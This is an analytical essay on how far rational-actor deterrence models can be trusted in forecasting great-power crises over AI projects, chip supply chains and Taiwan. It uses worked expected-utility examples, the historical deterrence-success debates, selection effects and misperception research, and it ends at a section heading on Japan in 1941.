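# How far rational-actor deterrence logic can be trusted in forecasting great-power crises in the AI era

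## The deterrence model and the crises it is asked to forecast

Deterrence is the use of a threat to persuade another state to leave things as they are. American strategists such as Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling developed formal theories of it after 1945, as they tried to work out how the United States could keep the Soviet Union from attacking it or its allies. Analysts still usually start from this work when predicting whether one great power will attack another. Its core is rational-actor logic, in which the analyst assumes that a government weighs the expected costs and benefits of its options and picks the best one given its beliefs. On this assumption, a state holds back when it expects an attack to do it more harm than good. Scholars in a rival tradition draw on case studies and psychology, and have documented leaders who misread their opponents and began wars that ruined them.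 The two traditions can lead to different forecasts for new crises over AI projects, the chips and minerals those projects need, and Taiwan, whose factories make most of the best chips.

### Threats and their kinds

According to *Deterrence theory* (Quackenbush, 2010), a state that wants to deter an attack must persuade the potential attacker that it has an effective military capability, could inflict unacceptable harm, and would carry out its threat. Compellence uses threats to make a rival do or undo something, as when the United States demanded in 1962 that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba.

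General deterrence keeps a challenge from arising. *Understanding Deterrence* (Mazarr, 2021) gives the example of the United States' repeated promises, over decades, to defend Western Europe. Immediate deterrence aims to stop an attack after a challenge has come, as Washington tried to do whenever it feared an imminent Soviet move against Berlin. Extended deterrence protects a third party. The American pledge to defend its NATO allies was an example, and it led to constant argument over whether the United States would really "sacrifice New York for Paris". That argument was about credibility, which is how likely the other side thinks the threat is to be carried out. Resolve is how much loss a state will accept to reach a goal. North Vietnam showed great resolve in the 1960s when it chose to fight the long and punishing war the United States was threatening rather than give up on reunification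 (Jervis, *Deterrence and Perception*).

Forecasting whether general deterrence will hold is different from forecasting whether immediate deterrence will. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) point out that general deterrence has already failed once a crisis erupts. According to Mazarr, most classic studies find immediate deterrence harder, because by then the challenger may have committed itself too far to back down. A forecaster can therefore be more confident that a threat will deter before a crisis than that the same threat will deter during one, such as two weeks into a blockade.

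### The basic model

A challenger can attack or leave the status quo alone. If it attacks, a defender either resists, which means war, or gives way. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, use this two-step game because it stays close to the reasoning in earlier work such as Huth and Russett, in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, which tested an expected-utility model on 54 historical cases. With simple payoffs, the challenger attacks when

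q(πV − C) + (1 − q)V > S

Here q is the chance that the defender resists (the credibility of its threat), π is the challenger's chance of winning the war, V is the value of the prize, C is the cost of war, and S is the value of the status quo. All five are the challenger's estimates.

Suppose a challenger values the prize at V = 100 and the status quo at S = 40, has a probability π = 0.4 of winning a war, and would lose C = 30 by fighting. War is worth 0.4 × 100 − 30 = 10 to the challenger, and an unopposed grab is worth 100. If the chance of resistance is q, attacking is worth 10q + 100(1 − q), or 100 − 90q, which exceeds 40 only if q is below about 0.67. The challenger therefore attacks if it puts the chance of resistance at 60 per cent, but not if it puts it at 70 per cent. In general the threshold is (V − S) divided by (V − (πV − C)), and it moves a good deal when one input changes.

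| Change to the example | Value of war | Attack pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.67 |
| Cost of war 60 instead of 30 | −20 | 0.50 |
| Chance of winning 0.1 instead of 0.4 | −20 | 0.50 |
| Chance of winning 0.7 instead of 0.4 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Status quo worth 20 instead of 40 | 10 | 0.89 |
| Status quo worth 5 instead of 40 | 10 | any value |

A defender can raise the attacker's cost of war by threatening punishment, such as nuclear escalation or heavy sanctions, or lower the attacker's chance of winning by putting forces in its way, which strategists call denial. With these numbers, adding 30 points of cost has the same effect as cutting the chance of victory by 30 percentage points. Mazarr reports, however, that most classic studies rate denial as more reliable, since an aggressor may doubt that the defender will carry out a punishment that exposes the defender to escalation.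 A bigger threatened punishment can therefore raise C but lower q.

The value of the status quo tends to get less attention. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare faults earlier theorists for focusing on the defender's threat and overlooking how satisfied the challenger is with the existing order. He calls a threat "capable" only if the challenger prefers the status quo to the war that would follow. If the status quo (S) is worth 5 to the challenger and war is worth 10, the threat is not capable, and even certain resistance will not prevent the attack. Mazarr's examples of Japan in 1941 and Iraq in 1990 come close to this, because both governments feared collapse if they did nothing. A government that expects to fall behind permanently may put a low value on the status quo even when its present position is comfortable.

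The challenger's estimate of q depends on what the defender would choose. If the defender would rather yield than fight, and the challenger knows it, q is zero. This seems to rule out deterrence between nuclear powers, since war seems the worst outcome for both. Schelling's answer was a threat that leaves something to chance, in which the defender threatens only to take steps that raise the risk of war starting by accident. Quackenbush rejects this on the ground that the First World War, the standard example of an accidental war, resulted from deliberate decisions. That is a weak reason to reject it, because accidental escalation may be possible even if 1914 is a poor example. Zagare and the mathematician Marc Kilgour instead drop the assumption that war is always the worst outcome. Some states would rather fight than yield over some stakes, which makes their threats believable. A forecaster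 then has to judge whether a particular defender would fight over a particular stake, which takes evidence from outside the theory.

The inequality gives a yes or a no, and forecasters need probabilities. Signorino and Tarar supply them by assuming that each government knows something about its own payoffs that nobody else can see. They treat that hidden part of each payoff as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability of attack becomes

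Φ( [q(πV − C) + (1 − q)V − S] / [σ√(q² + (1 − q)² + 1)] )

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Keep the original numbers, set q at 0.8 and let σ be 20. Attacking is worth 28, which is 12 less than the status quo, so the plain inequality predicts peace. The probabilistic version still gives a 32 per cent chance of attack. As σ grows, the answer drifts towards a coin toss. Much of the confidence in a statement like "they would never do it, it would cost too much" comes from leaving this term out.

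### Two meanings of "rational"

Critics and defenders of the model often misunderstand each other because "rational" can mean choosing well given one's beliefs, or can also require that those beliefs be well founded. Game theorists mean only the first, which they call instrumental rationality. Zagare (2013), in *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*, allows that a rational actor's goals might rest on misinformation or strong emotion, and might even be disastrous. Procedural rationality, the more demanding idea, requires the decision-maker to gather the available information and carefully compare the options and their risks before choosing.

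The first meaning is enough to explain a decision after the fact. A historian can look for a leader's beliefs in the archives, put them into the inequality and see whether the choice follows. A forecaster rarely has those beliefs and uses estimates drawn from public evidence instead, which is safe only if the leader's beliefs track the same evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a q of 0.8, but the leader believes it is 0.5. The leader then values attacking at 55 and the status quo at 40, and so attacks. That choice fits the model, but a forecaster who used 0.8 would have wrongly predicted peace.

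Quackenbush defends the assumption of rationality partly by arguing that showing a choice to be irrational is "immensely difficult if not impossible", since one would have to prove that the actor deliberately chose against its own preferences as it saw the situation. But if almost any act is rational under some set of beliefs, the assumption excludes very little until someone specifies those beliefs. Jervis makes this point in *Rational Deterrence*, arguing that values, beliefs and calculations lie outside rational theories and that only empirical work can supply them.

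The misperception tradition, which Jervis helped found, is best read as a claim about those inputs and the process that produces them. Leaders can misjudge what a rival values as well as whether it will fight. In 1903 Theodore Roosevelt warned that he would send troops to Cuba if fighters there raided American property. The threat was clear and both Cuban factions believed it, but they thought the intervention Roosevelt meant as a punishment would help them, so they set about harassing Americans. Jervis also describes a faulty process, in which statesmen assume, with more confidence than the evidence warrants, that others see the world as they do. A forecaster can correct a wrong input by revising the estimate of q or C. A faulty process is harder to correct for, because the forecaster needs to know the direction and size of the errors, and Jervis holds that many case-study findings cannot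 be reconciled with rationality at all.

### What it means to trust a forecast

The trustworthiness of a forecasting method can be measured. A method is well calibrated if events it gives a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

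If one of ten crises ends in an attack, a forecaster who gave each a 10 per cent chance of attack makes nine squared errors of 0.01 and one of 0.81, averaging 0.09. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the dangerous crisis from the safe ones. An analyst who ruled out an attack every time scores 0.10, which is barely worse, despite being certain and wrong in the case that mattered most. A third forecaster, who gave 60 per cent to the crisis that ended in attack and 5 per cent to each of the others, scores about 0.018.

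Great-power crises are rare, and ten cases are too few to distinguish a cautious forecaster from a dogmatic one. Scholars also disagree about how to score past crises. According to Fearon (2002), Huth and Russett counted 34 successes in 58 attempts at extended immediate deterrence, while Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten of the cases and at most two of the successes. Any assessment of the model must therefore rely largely on evidence about its separate parts.

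### Compute and the three kinds of crisis

Compute is the computing power, mainly advanced chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI systems. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the main suppliers. The American company Nvidia designs the leading accelerators, the chips that do most AI work. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is central to making and packaging such chips. The Dutch firm ASML holds a unique place in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits, and a few Korean and American firms make the fast memory that accelerators need. Making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Losing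 one input can therefore halt production far downstream.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares in per cent, to measure supplier concentration at each step of the AI supply chain. A single supplier scores 10,000, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of leading AI models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410. Further up the chain, high-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100, gallium production close to 9,800 and leading-edge lithography the full 10,000. Steps like these are chokepoints, which one firm or country controls and others cannot quickly replace. Akimitsu adds that the danger is losing an input altogether, since a rise in its price hardly changes the cost of the finished product, of which the input is a very small part.

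TSMC's position is the best known of these. The company took a record 72.5 per cent of the pure-play foundry market, the business of making chips to other firms' designs, in the second quarter of 2026, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reported from TrendForce data. News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world's chips* (2026) cites Counterpoint's figure of 75 per cent of contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter, and an April 2024 US Commerce Department estimate that TSMC made more than 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. These company figures somewhat overstate Taiwan's share, since TSMC also has a growing complex in Arizona. There is little spare capacity to cover a loss. Wang's *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters in June 2026 that demand had exceeded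 what the company could supply.

In one kind of crisis, a government that fears a rival will be first to build AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them) may threaten to sabotage the rival's project. If the project is already under way, demanding that the rival stop is compellence rather than deterrence. Supply crises begin when a government withholds chips, chipmaking machines or minerals to change a rival's policy or slow the rival down. In a Taiwan crisis, the United States would be trying to deter China from attacking a third party, and the factories that both economies rely on would be inside the war zone.

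Compute links the deterrence model's inputs across all three crises. Export controls on chips can slow a rival's AI project, but they also reduce what that rival would lose if Taiwan's factories stopped. A government that believes AI will decide the future balance of power places less value on a status quo in which it trails, whether the dispute is over a data centre or an island. A forecaster who multiplies separate probabilities for the three crises, as if they were independent, will probably understate the chance that they occur together.

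## How often deterrent threats have worked

Much of the argument over how often deterrent threats succeed concerns one list of 58 crises between 1885 and 1983, all cases of extended immediate deterrence. The list revises the 54 cases that Huth and Russett tested in 1984. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) reports that Huth and Russett counted 34 successes on the revised list, or 59 per cent. Lebow and Stein's stricter reading gives at most two in ten. A forecaster looking for a base rate therefore has to choose between about 60 per cent and at most 20 per cent, although both pairs of scholars studied the same events and agreed on what success meant.

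### What counts as a success

Both pairs held that immediate deterrence succeeds when a challenger is considering force but holds back because the defender has persuaded it that the consequences would be unacceptable. They disagreed about how to tell whether a government was considering force. Huth and Russett relied on behaviour. As Fearon explains, they required, at a minimum, evidence in official statements or actions that some of the leaders shaping policy were recommending or considering force. They looked for similar evidence that the defender intended to resist. They counted deterrence as a failure if the challenger attacked or if the defender made large concessions under threat of force.

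Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, objected that troop movements reveal little about intent, since governments move troops for many reasons. They wanted documents and other historical evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack and the defender seriously meant to resist. By this standard, they rejected more than 40 cases. For example, they held that Germany never seriously considered attacking France over Morocco in 1911, and that Iraq's threat to Kuwait in 1961 was probably a bluff. The only case they accepted as a solid success was an American warning that kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964. Even that case does not fit the definition well, because the United States had threatened to suspend economic aid, not to fight.

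The two pairs also disagreed about Soviet pressure on Turkey in 1946. Lebow and Stein cited historians who regard the pressure as purely diplomatic and present evidence that the Turks understood it that way. Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, replied that they had used British intelligence reports of Soviet military movements in March 1946. They considered Turkish or American officials' views of Soviet intentions irrelevant to whether Moscow had made a threat.

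Huth and Russett agreed that intent mattered, but objected that Lebow and Stein had no fixed rules for judging it that another researcher could apply without knowing how each crisis ended. For some crises, the documents are not available. They also argued that keeping only the serious challengers suits Lebow and Stein's study of how strong motives distort leaders' judgement, but biases a test of when deterrence works. This is a good objection, since a state that threatened half-heartedly and then retreated may be the kind that a defender's threat can stop. But Lebow and Stein were also right that if nobody meant to attack, Huth and Russett were crediting the threat with a peace that would have held anyway.

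Deterrence outcomes are hard to classify partly because leaders in a crisis seldom choose simply between attacking and doing nothing. In 1938 Hitler wanted to attack Czechoslovakia. Britain and France signalled, haltingly, that they might fight, and then gave him the Sudetenland at Munich. Huth and Russett called this a failure of deterrence, while Lebow and Stein first called it a partial success and later a failure. Fearon thinks that the threats and the concessions both helped prevent an imminent attack, so a yes-or-no coding cannot capture what happened. Danilovic (2001), in *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, later compiled a new list of crises from 1895 to 1985 that included compromise as a middle outcome.

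### Fearon's explanation

Fearon argues that better coding would not have ended the dispute, because the crises on the list are not a random sample of situations in which one state might attack another. Governments chose to enter them based partly on how they expected the defender to respond. This selection effect influences every stage of a crisis.

A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down usually faces a penalty at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. This risk discourages threats from governments that want an easy gain but would retreat if they met resistance. Governments that are willing to fight have less to fear, because they are less likely to back down. The risk therefore filters out weakly motivated states, first when they consider a threat and again at each step of escalation.

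The filter is stricter when the challenger expects the defender to fight. Few opportunists will challenge a country whose protector looks resolute, so the states that do challenge it tend to be highly motivated. The defender can see this, so it has little reason to bluff, and any threat it does make is probably sincere. But the challenger expected that threat before the crisis began and went ahead anyway, so hearing it changes little.

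Opportunistic states mount challenges when they expect no resistance. The defender may then be tempted to bluff, which makes its threat less believable. The threat can still work, because it surprises a challenger that was not prepared to run much risk.

In the basic model, a less credible threat can deter an attack when a more credible one fails. Suppose a challenger attacks only if it thinks the chance of resistance is below 0.67, and it begins a crisis believing the chance is 0.2. A warning that raises its estimate to 0.7 will deter it. Another challenger values the status quo less and will attack if its estimate is below 0.89. A warning that raises its estimate from 0.8 to 0.85 is more credible than the first warning but will not deter it.

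The effect on success rates can be large. In the following invented example, 100 states each have a grievance against a neighbour, and the neighbour's protector has made either a weak or a strong commitment to defend it. Once a crisis starts, the protector's threat stops all of the opportunistic states and none of the determined ones.

| | Weak commitment | Strong commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists that challenge | 40 | 2 |
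| Determined states that challenge | 20 | 10 |
| Challenges that threats stop | 40 of 60 (67%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Attacks | 20 | 10 |

The strong commitment halves the number of attacks, mostly by preventing 48 challenges. Lists of crises leave these out, so a researcher who studied only the crises would see the success rate of threats fall from 67 to 17 per cent and might conclude that strong commitments backfire.

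The same invented crises can also reproduce the dispute over coding. If a researcher pools all 72, threats succeeded in 42, or 58 per cent, which happens to be close to Huth and Russett's figure. A historian who excludes the opportunists, arguing that they never seriously meant to attack, is left with 30 crises and no successes. Lebow and Stein similarly kept only the cases with serious intentions on both sides. They attributed the low success rate to psychological biases in strongly motivated leaders, but rational leaders who choose their crises could produce the same figures.

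Fearon argues that a threat would be more likely to work if the defender could make it more credible without changing anything else in the crisis. The opposite pattern, in which more credible threats fail more often, appears only in comparisons between crises, because those threats tend to meet more determined opponents.

### July 1914 and Venezuela

In July 1914 Austria-Hungary, backed by Germany, confronted three possible opponents, and leaders in Vienna and Berlin had different expectations of each. They were almost certain that Serbia would fight rather than accept the Austrian ultimatum. When Serbia mobilised, its threat to resist was entirely believable, but it had no effect because the Austrians had already taken it into account.

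Early in July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his assistant Kurt Riezler that a local war against Serbia and a continental war against Russia and France were about equally likely. He thought a world war that included Britain was possible but less likely. Reports of Russian military preparations began to reach Berlin on 26 July. Bethmann soon concluded that Russia would probably fight, and he responded by trying to make it look responsible for the war. He had accepted at least an even chance of Russian intervention when he backed Austria, so a credible Russian threat gave him little reason to stop.

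German leaders found Britain's threat to fight the least credible of the three. They discounted its early warnings, and some still hoped for British neutrality until Britain declared war on 4 August. Yet it was the only threat that made Bethmann try to change course. On the night of 29 July, Berlin received a clearer warning from Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, that Britain could not stand aside for long if France became involved. Bethmann then cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint, but by then the Austrians were too committed to reverse quickly.

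Fearon calls this evidence supportive rather than decisive. It depends partly on a guess about what an earlier British warning would have achieved, and Germany's view of Russia may have depended on its view of Britain. The historian Marc Trachtenberg attributes Bethmann's change of course mainly to news of Russia's partial mobilisation, which would weaken the comparison if he is right. Grey did not know whether the cabinet and the public would support a war, so German doubts about Britain were reasonable up to a point. Even a perfectly informed forecaster in late July could only have estimated the probability of British intervention.

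Fearon's other comparison is with a crisis of 1902–03, when Germany sent gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts and compensate German nationals for property lost in a civil war. In November 1902 the American secretary of state, John Hay, told the Germans that the United States would regret the use of force but not oppose it, as long as nobody took territory. Theodore Roosevelt then surprised them by massing naval power in the Caribbean, while American diplomats issued veiled warnings. Germany accepted arbitration. Historians still disagree about whether Roosevelt gave the German ambassador a private ultimatum, and it is doubtful he would have gone to war. Russia's threat in 1914 was more credible, but it failed. Germany had much more at stake than it had in Venezuela, and it had expected Russian opposition.

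These cases do not rule out Lebow and Stein's explanation, because a leader who ignores a threat out of bias and one who has already taken it into account will both press on. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the leader expected beforehand. Riezler's diary provides some evidence of what German leaders expected from Russia, and it supports Fearon's explanation. Germany's persistent hope that Britain would stay out is harder to classify, because it could have been wishful thinking or reasonable discounting of a threat that might have been a bluff.

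### Alliances in the statistical record

If Fearon is right, deterrent threats should fail more often during a crisis when something had already signalled the defender's commitment before it began. Huth and Russett found an early hint of this in 1984. In their study, threats succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties to the threatened country and when the local military balance favoured the defender, but there was no systematic link between success and a formal alliance. Fearon reports that their results in fact linked alliances with failure, and that Huth and Russett had already suggested the core of a selection explanation.

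Fearon tested the idea more broadly with Huth's data. As he expected, defenders were more likely to fight for allies and nearby countries, but threats on behalf of those countries failed more often. Also as he expected, defenders were less likely to fight for countries they had supplied with arms, but threats on behalf of those countries succeeded more often. Trade did not fit the pattern, because defenders were more likely to fight for close trading partners and threats on their behalf also succeeded more often. It is encouraging that three of the four results fit, but all four come from the same 58 disputed cases.

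Signorino and Tarar used the same crises to estimate the attacker's and defender's choices together. They found that an alliance made the defender more likely to fight and was also associated with a higher value of war for the attacker, which is what selection would produce. Another possible explanation is that challengers target allies whose guarantees they doubt. Signorino and Tarar thought this less likely because defenders tended to honour their alliances, so the challengers would have to be systematically mistaken. Scholars in the misperception tradition would not accept that argument, because they think challengers often make such mistakes.

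Their model gets 96 per cent of the attackers' decisions right, compared with 59 per cent for always predicting "no attack". But they fitted it to crises whose outcomes were already known, using 21 estimated coefficients for 58 cases after dropping the variables that were not statistically significant. A model that flexible can match past crises closely and still predict new ones badly.

The defender's conduct during a crisis also seems to matter. In *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988), Huth found that threats worked more often when the defender could deny the challenger a quick, decisive victory and when it answered diplomatic and military moves in kind. Signorino and Tarar also found that proportionate military preparations and "firm-but-flexible" diplomacy made attack less likely. They suggest, following Huth, that such conduct shows resolve while letting the challenger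 back down without losing face.

Testing whether alliances prevent challenges in the first place requires data on countries that were never challenged as well as those that were. The political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds used such data for 1816 to 1944 in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003). She found that a state was less likely to face a militarised dispute when outside powers had promised to defend it. Together with the crisis results, this is close to the pattern in the invented example, where well-protected countries face fewer but more dangerous challenges.

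### RAND's study of what deters

*What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan, Demus and colleagues, 2018) combines case studies with a quantitative analysis of American extended deterrence since 1945. The study comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that does much of its work for the US military, and concentrates on large conventional attacks on American allies and other countries. According to NSI's summary of a talk by Mazarr, also titled *What Deters and Why* (2018), the team identified 12 variables and grouped them under three questions: how motivated the potential aggressor is, whether the defender has been clear about what it wants to prevent and how it would respond, and whether the aggressor finds the threat credible and intimidating.

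The RAND team found that the aggressor's motivation mattered most. The World Economic Forum's *The keys to preventing conflict between countries* (2018), which summarises the report, says that weakly motivated aggressors are easy to deter and intensely motivated ones sometimes impossible. It adds that large-scale aggression more often comes from desperation about threats to security or status than from opportunism. The RAND team therefore recommended combining clear commitments with concessions that ease an opponent's fears. For the Baltic states, this meant reaffirming NATO's guarantee and strengthening its battalions there, but keeping the most provocative American systems out of the region. In a later talk, summarised in NSI's *What Deters and Why in Taiwan, Korea, and the Gray Zone* (2021), Mazarr warned against equating deterrence with military presence, which is only one of the variables.

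Fearon's argument suggests that desperate states would be common among attackers even if the world were full of opportunists, because general deterrence, and then immediate deterrence, would already have stopped most of the opportunists. The finding about desperation therefore helps in judging who is likely to attack despite a strong commitment, but it does not show that opportunism would stay rare if commitments weakened.

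The RAND framework also risks circularity, because any state that attacked despite a serious threat will look intensely motivated afterwards. An analyst using it to forecast has to judge motivation from evidence available before the decision, such as what leaders say they will lose by waiting.

### The long peace

The best-known evidence for general deterrence is that no nuclear war has happened and that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. The usual explanation, given by the American think tank Defense Priorities, is that nuclear weapons make leaders especially cautious about any step that could escalate, which discourages even conventional war between nuclear-armed states. This caution has limits, since India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

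The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the superpowers would probably have stayed at peace without the bomb, because they remembered the Second World War and knew that another conventional war on that scale would be a catastrophe. He added that both were fairly content with their positions and that Soviet doctrine favoured revolution and subversion over direct attack on the West. Mueller compared nuclear war to a jump from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional war to a jump from the fifth floor, and argued that anyone reasonably happy with life would avoid both.

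His objection applies the point about motivation to the whole Cold War. A state that does not want to attack will not attack, whether or not anyone threatens it. Mazarr notes in *Understanding Deterrence* (2021) that the Soviet Union could have seized Norway at almost any time but chose not to because of the wider consequences. Deterrence may explain that restraint, but Moscow would have shown the same restraint if it had not wanted Norway much. Memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second, however, so memory alone is a weak explanation for the peace after 1945. Nobody can rerun the period without nuclear weapons to see which explanation is right.

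Having only one history also limits how precisely forecasters can estimate the size of the risk. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the 77 years since have passed without nuclear war. If the risk had been a steady 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been about 46 per cent (0.99 to the power of 77). At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have been about 93 per cent. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk, so a forecaster who began by thinking the two equally plausible should now favour the lower one by about two to one. The record is strong evidence against a steady risk of 4 per cent a year, which would have left only a 4 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for so long.

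The result also depends on which absence of war the forecaster counts. In *What deters Russia* (September 2021), Giles wrote that the absence of major multinational conflict in Europe pointed to successful deterrence, mainly by NATO, although he also stressed how common hostile Russian acts were. Five months later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The invasion did not contradict his point about NATO, because Ukraine was not a member. But an analyst who had used decades of peace among NATO members to estimate the danger to Ukraine would have used the wrong group of countries.

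### Forecasting before and after a challenge

Before a challenge, a forecaster can reasonably assume that a clear commitment by a capable defender lowers the risk of attack. The 34 successes in 58 crises are of very little use for estimating this risk, because every state on the list had already issued a threat. A better starting point is how often comparable states with comparable grievances have attacked, counting all the years in which nothing happened. The forecaster can then adjust that rate for how badly this state wants change.

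A challenge should then sharply raise the estimated chance of an attack, and by more when the commitment was strong. In the invented example, a strong commitment lowers the chance that any one of the discontented states will attack from 20 to 10 per cent. Once a state has challenged, the chance that it will attack is 33 per cent if the commitment was weak and 83 per cent if it was strong. Real crises will not produce such tidy figures, but the more an alliance reassured a forecaster before a crisis, the more a challenge to it should alarm them.

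The most useful evidence at that stage is what the challenger expected when it began. A repeated warning that the challenger had already taken into account should barely change the forecast. News that the defender is more willing to fight than the challenger had supposed should change it more, especially if the challenger can still retreat without much harm. This evidence is easier to misread when leaders suffer little for bluffing. Fearon observes that Saddam Hussein was hard to read in late 1990 partly because nobody could tell whether backing down would hurt him at home.

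A forecaster should also estimate the chance of an attack separately from the chance of concessions, because a crisis can end peacefully when the defender gives way. If China blockaded Taiwan and the United States warned it to lift the blockade or face war, the forecaster should give that warning much more weight if Beijing had expected Washington to stay out than if it had planned for American intervention.

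## Leaders who misread rivals or chose ruinous risks

Scholars of misperception have spent decades showing how leaders' beliefs go wrong. A forecaster can use their findings better by tying each to an input of the basic model: the chance that the defender resists (q), the chance of winning a war (π), the cost of war (C) or the value of the status quo (S).

### One wrong input is enough

In the worked example, the prize is worth 100, the status quo is worth 40, the chance of victory is 40 per cent and war costs 30. If q is 0.75, attacking is worth 32.5, which is less than the status quo, so a well-informed leader does not attack. If a leader wrongly believes that war would cost only 10, attacking appears to be worth 47.5, so that leader attacks despite taking the defender's threat seriously. A forecaster who used the true cost would have predicted peace.

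| Input | True value | The leader attacks if it seems |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of resistance (q) | 0.75 | below 0.67 |
| Chance of winning (π) | 0.40 | above 0.50 |
| Cost of war (C) | 30 | below 20 |
| Value of the status quo (S) | 40 | below 32.5 |

Smaller errors can have the same effect if they all make attacking look better. Neither putting the cost of war at 24 nor putting the chance of victory at 46 per cent is enough to make this leader attack, but together they raise the estimated value of attacking to 41.5, just above the status quo. Random errors would often cancel out, so it matters a good deal whether leaders' errors have a common cause.

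### Where the errors come from

People tend to fit new information to what they already believe, so a leader's estimate of q can stay the same however many warnings arrive. Suppose a leader starts by giving the defender a 20 per cent chance of resisting, and a defender who means to fight is twice as likely to issue a warning as one who does not. Three independent warnings should raise the estimate to 67 per cent, the point at which the challenger in the example stops, but a leader who dismisses each warning as bluster stays at 20 per cent.

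Jervis does not think it is always irrational to explain away evidence against one's beliefs. The chemist Michael Polanyi did this with odd results in his laboratory every day, since chasing all of them would have ended his research, and leaders who turned out to be right also ignored evidence against their views. But people do not notice they are doing it, so they think events have confirmed their beliefs when those beliefs shaped how they read the events. As a result, leaders think outcomes are more predictable and risks smaller than the evidence supports. In one experiment Jervis cites, people gave ranges they were 90 per cent sure contained the right answer, and were right about 75 per cent of the time.

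Wishful thinking under pressure, or motivated bias, mainly lowers C and raises π. Lebow and Stein (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, report that challengers who gamble for gain are fairly uncommon. Many of the leaders they studied acted from need, because they faced trouble at home or expected their position abroad to get worse. Such a leader sees danger in both attacking and doing nothing. If no safer option turns up, the leader may settle on the least bad one, play up its merits and shut out warnings, a pattern the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann called defensive avoidance. In 1969 Egypt's leaders could neither accept Israel's hold on Sinai nor retake it, so they began a war of attrition along the Suez Canal. They convinced themselves that they could inflict heavy casualties without Israel escalating to stop them. Israel responded with bombing raids deep inside Egypt.

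Motivated bias links inputs that the basic model treats as separate. Suppose sanctions cut the value of the status quo in the example from 40 to 35. Attacking is still worth only 32.5, so the challenger should hold back. But if the pressure also makes the challenger's leader believe that war would cost 25 instead of 30, attacking seems worth 36.25, and the leader attacks. A forecaster who adjusts only S, the value of the status quo, will wrongly predict that the challenger holds back.

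Jervis writes that people tend to think the policy they favour is better in every respect, a related habit that need not involve wishful thinking. Before 1914, German leaders built a large navy and were belligerent toward Britain. They assumed that Britain's quarrels with France and Russia would eventually force it to come to terms with Germany, so they underestimated the harm in making another enemy.

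Defenders also err when they assume that a rival reads their threats as intended, which leads them to overestimate the challenger's estimate of q. In early 1965 John McNaughton, an American assistant secretary of defence, argued against sending Marines to Vietnam because Hanoi would take their tanks as a sign that the Americans meant to stay. He preferred a lightly equipped airborne brigade, to signal that they would leave after a settlement. Jervis doubts that such subtle signals get through, because the other side interprets them through its own beliefs and the sender rarely learns that the message failed.

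Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, bears mainly on S. They found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and often gamble to avoid a certain loss. This willingness to gamble is a form of risk acceptance, a preference for a gamble over a sure outcome with the same expected value.

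Suppose the leader in the example regards the whole prize as rightfully his, so his reference point is 100 and the status quo is a certain loss of 60. Attacking brings a 25 per cent chance of no loss, a 30 per cent chance of losing 30 (war and victory) and a 45 per cent chance of losing 130 (war and defeat). The average loss from attacking is 67.5, so a leader who compared averages would not attack. But if the pain of a loss grows with its square root, the certain loss carries a pain of 7.7 and the gamble an average pain of 6.8, so the leader attacks. A leader whose reference point was his present position would see no loss in the status quo and, under the same rule, would not attack.

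The square root exaggerates the effect. With the gentler curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the attack would still look slightly worse than the status quo. A forecaster should therefore expect fear of loss to change only close decisions. Finding the reference point in advance is harder, because leaders can feel they have lost something their country has not held for generations.

Subordinates who hide bad news mainly distort π. Officials who know what a leader wants tend to report whatever supports it, and the leader may then reason soundly from false reports. In May 1967 Egypt's war minister, Shams Badran, estimated that Egyptian forces could handle the American Sixth Fleet if it intervened for Israel. Lebow and Stein ask whether theorists should dismiss such an estimate as madness or count it as the kind of miscalculation that defeats deterrence. In the worked example, a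 staff that reports a 60 per cent chance of victory instead of 40 does as much damage as one that puts the cost of war at 10.

In the model, war follows only from a decision to attack, so the model leaves out escalation that no leader ordered. A pilot who strays across a border or a local commander who fires without permission can start a fight that neither government wants. Every option, including restraint, therefore carries some risk of accidental war, and that risk grows the longer a crisis lasts. If the risk were 1 per cent a day, it would reach about 12 per cent over thirteen days.

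### Japan and the oil embargo, 1941

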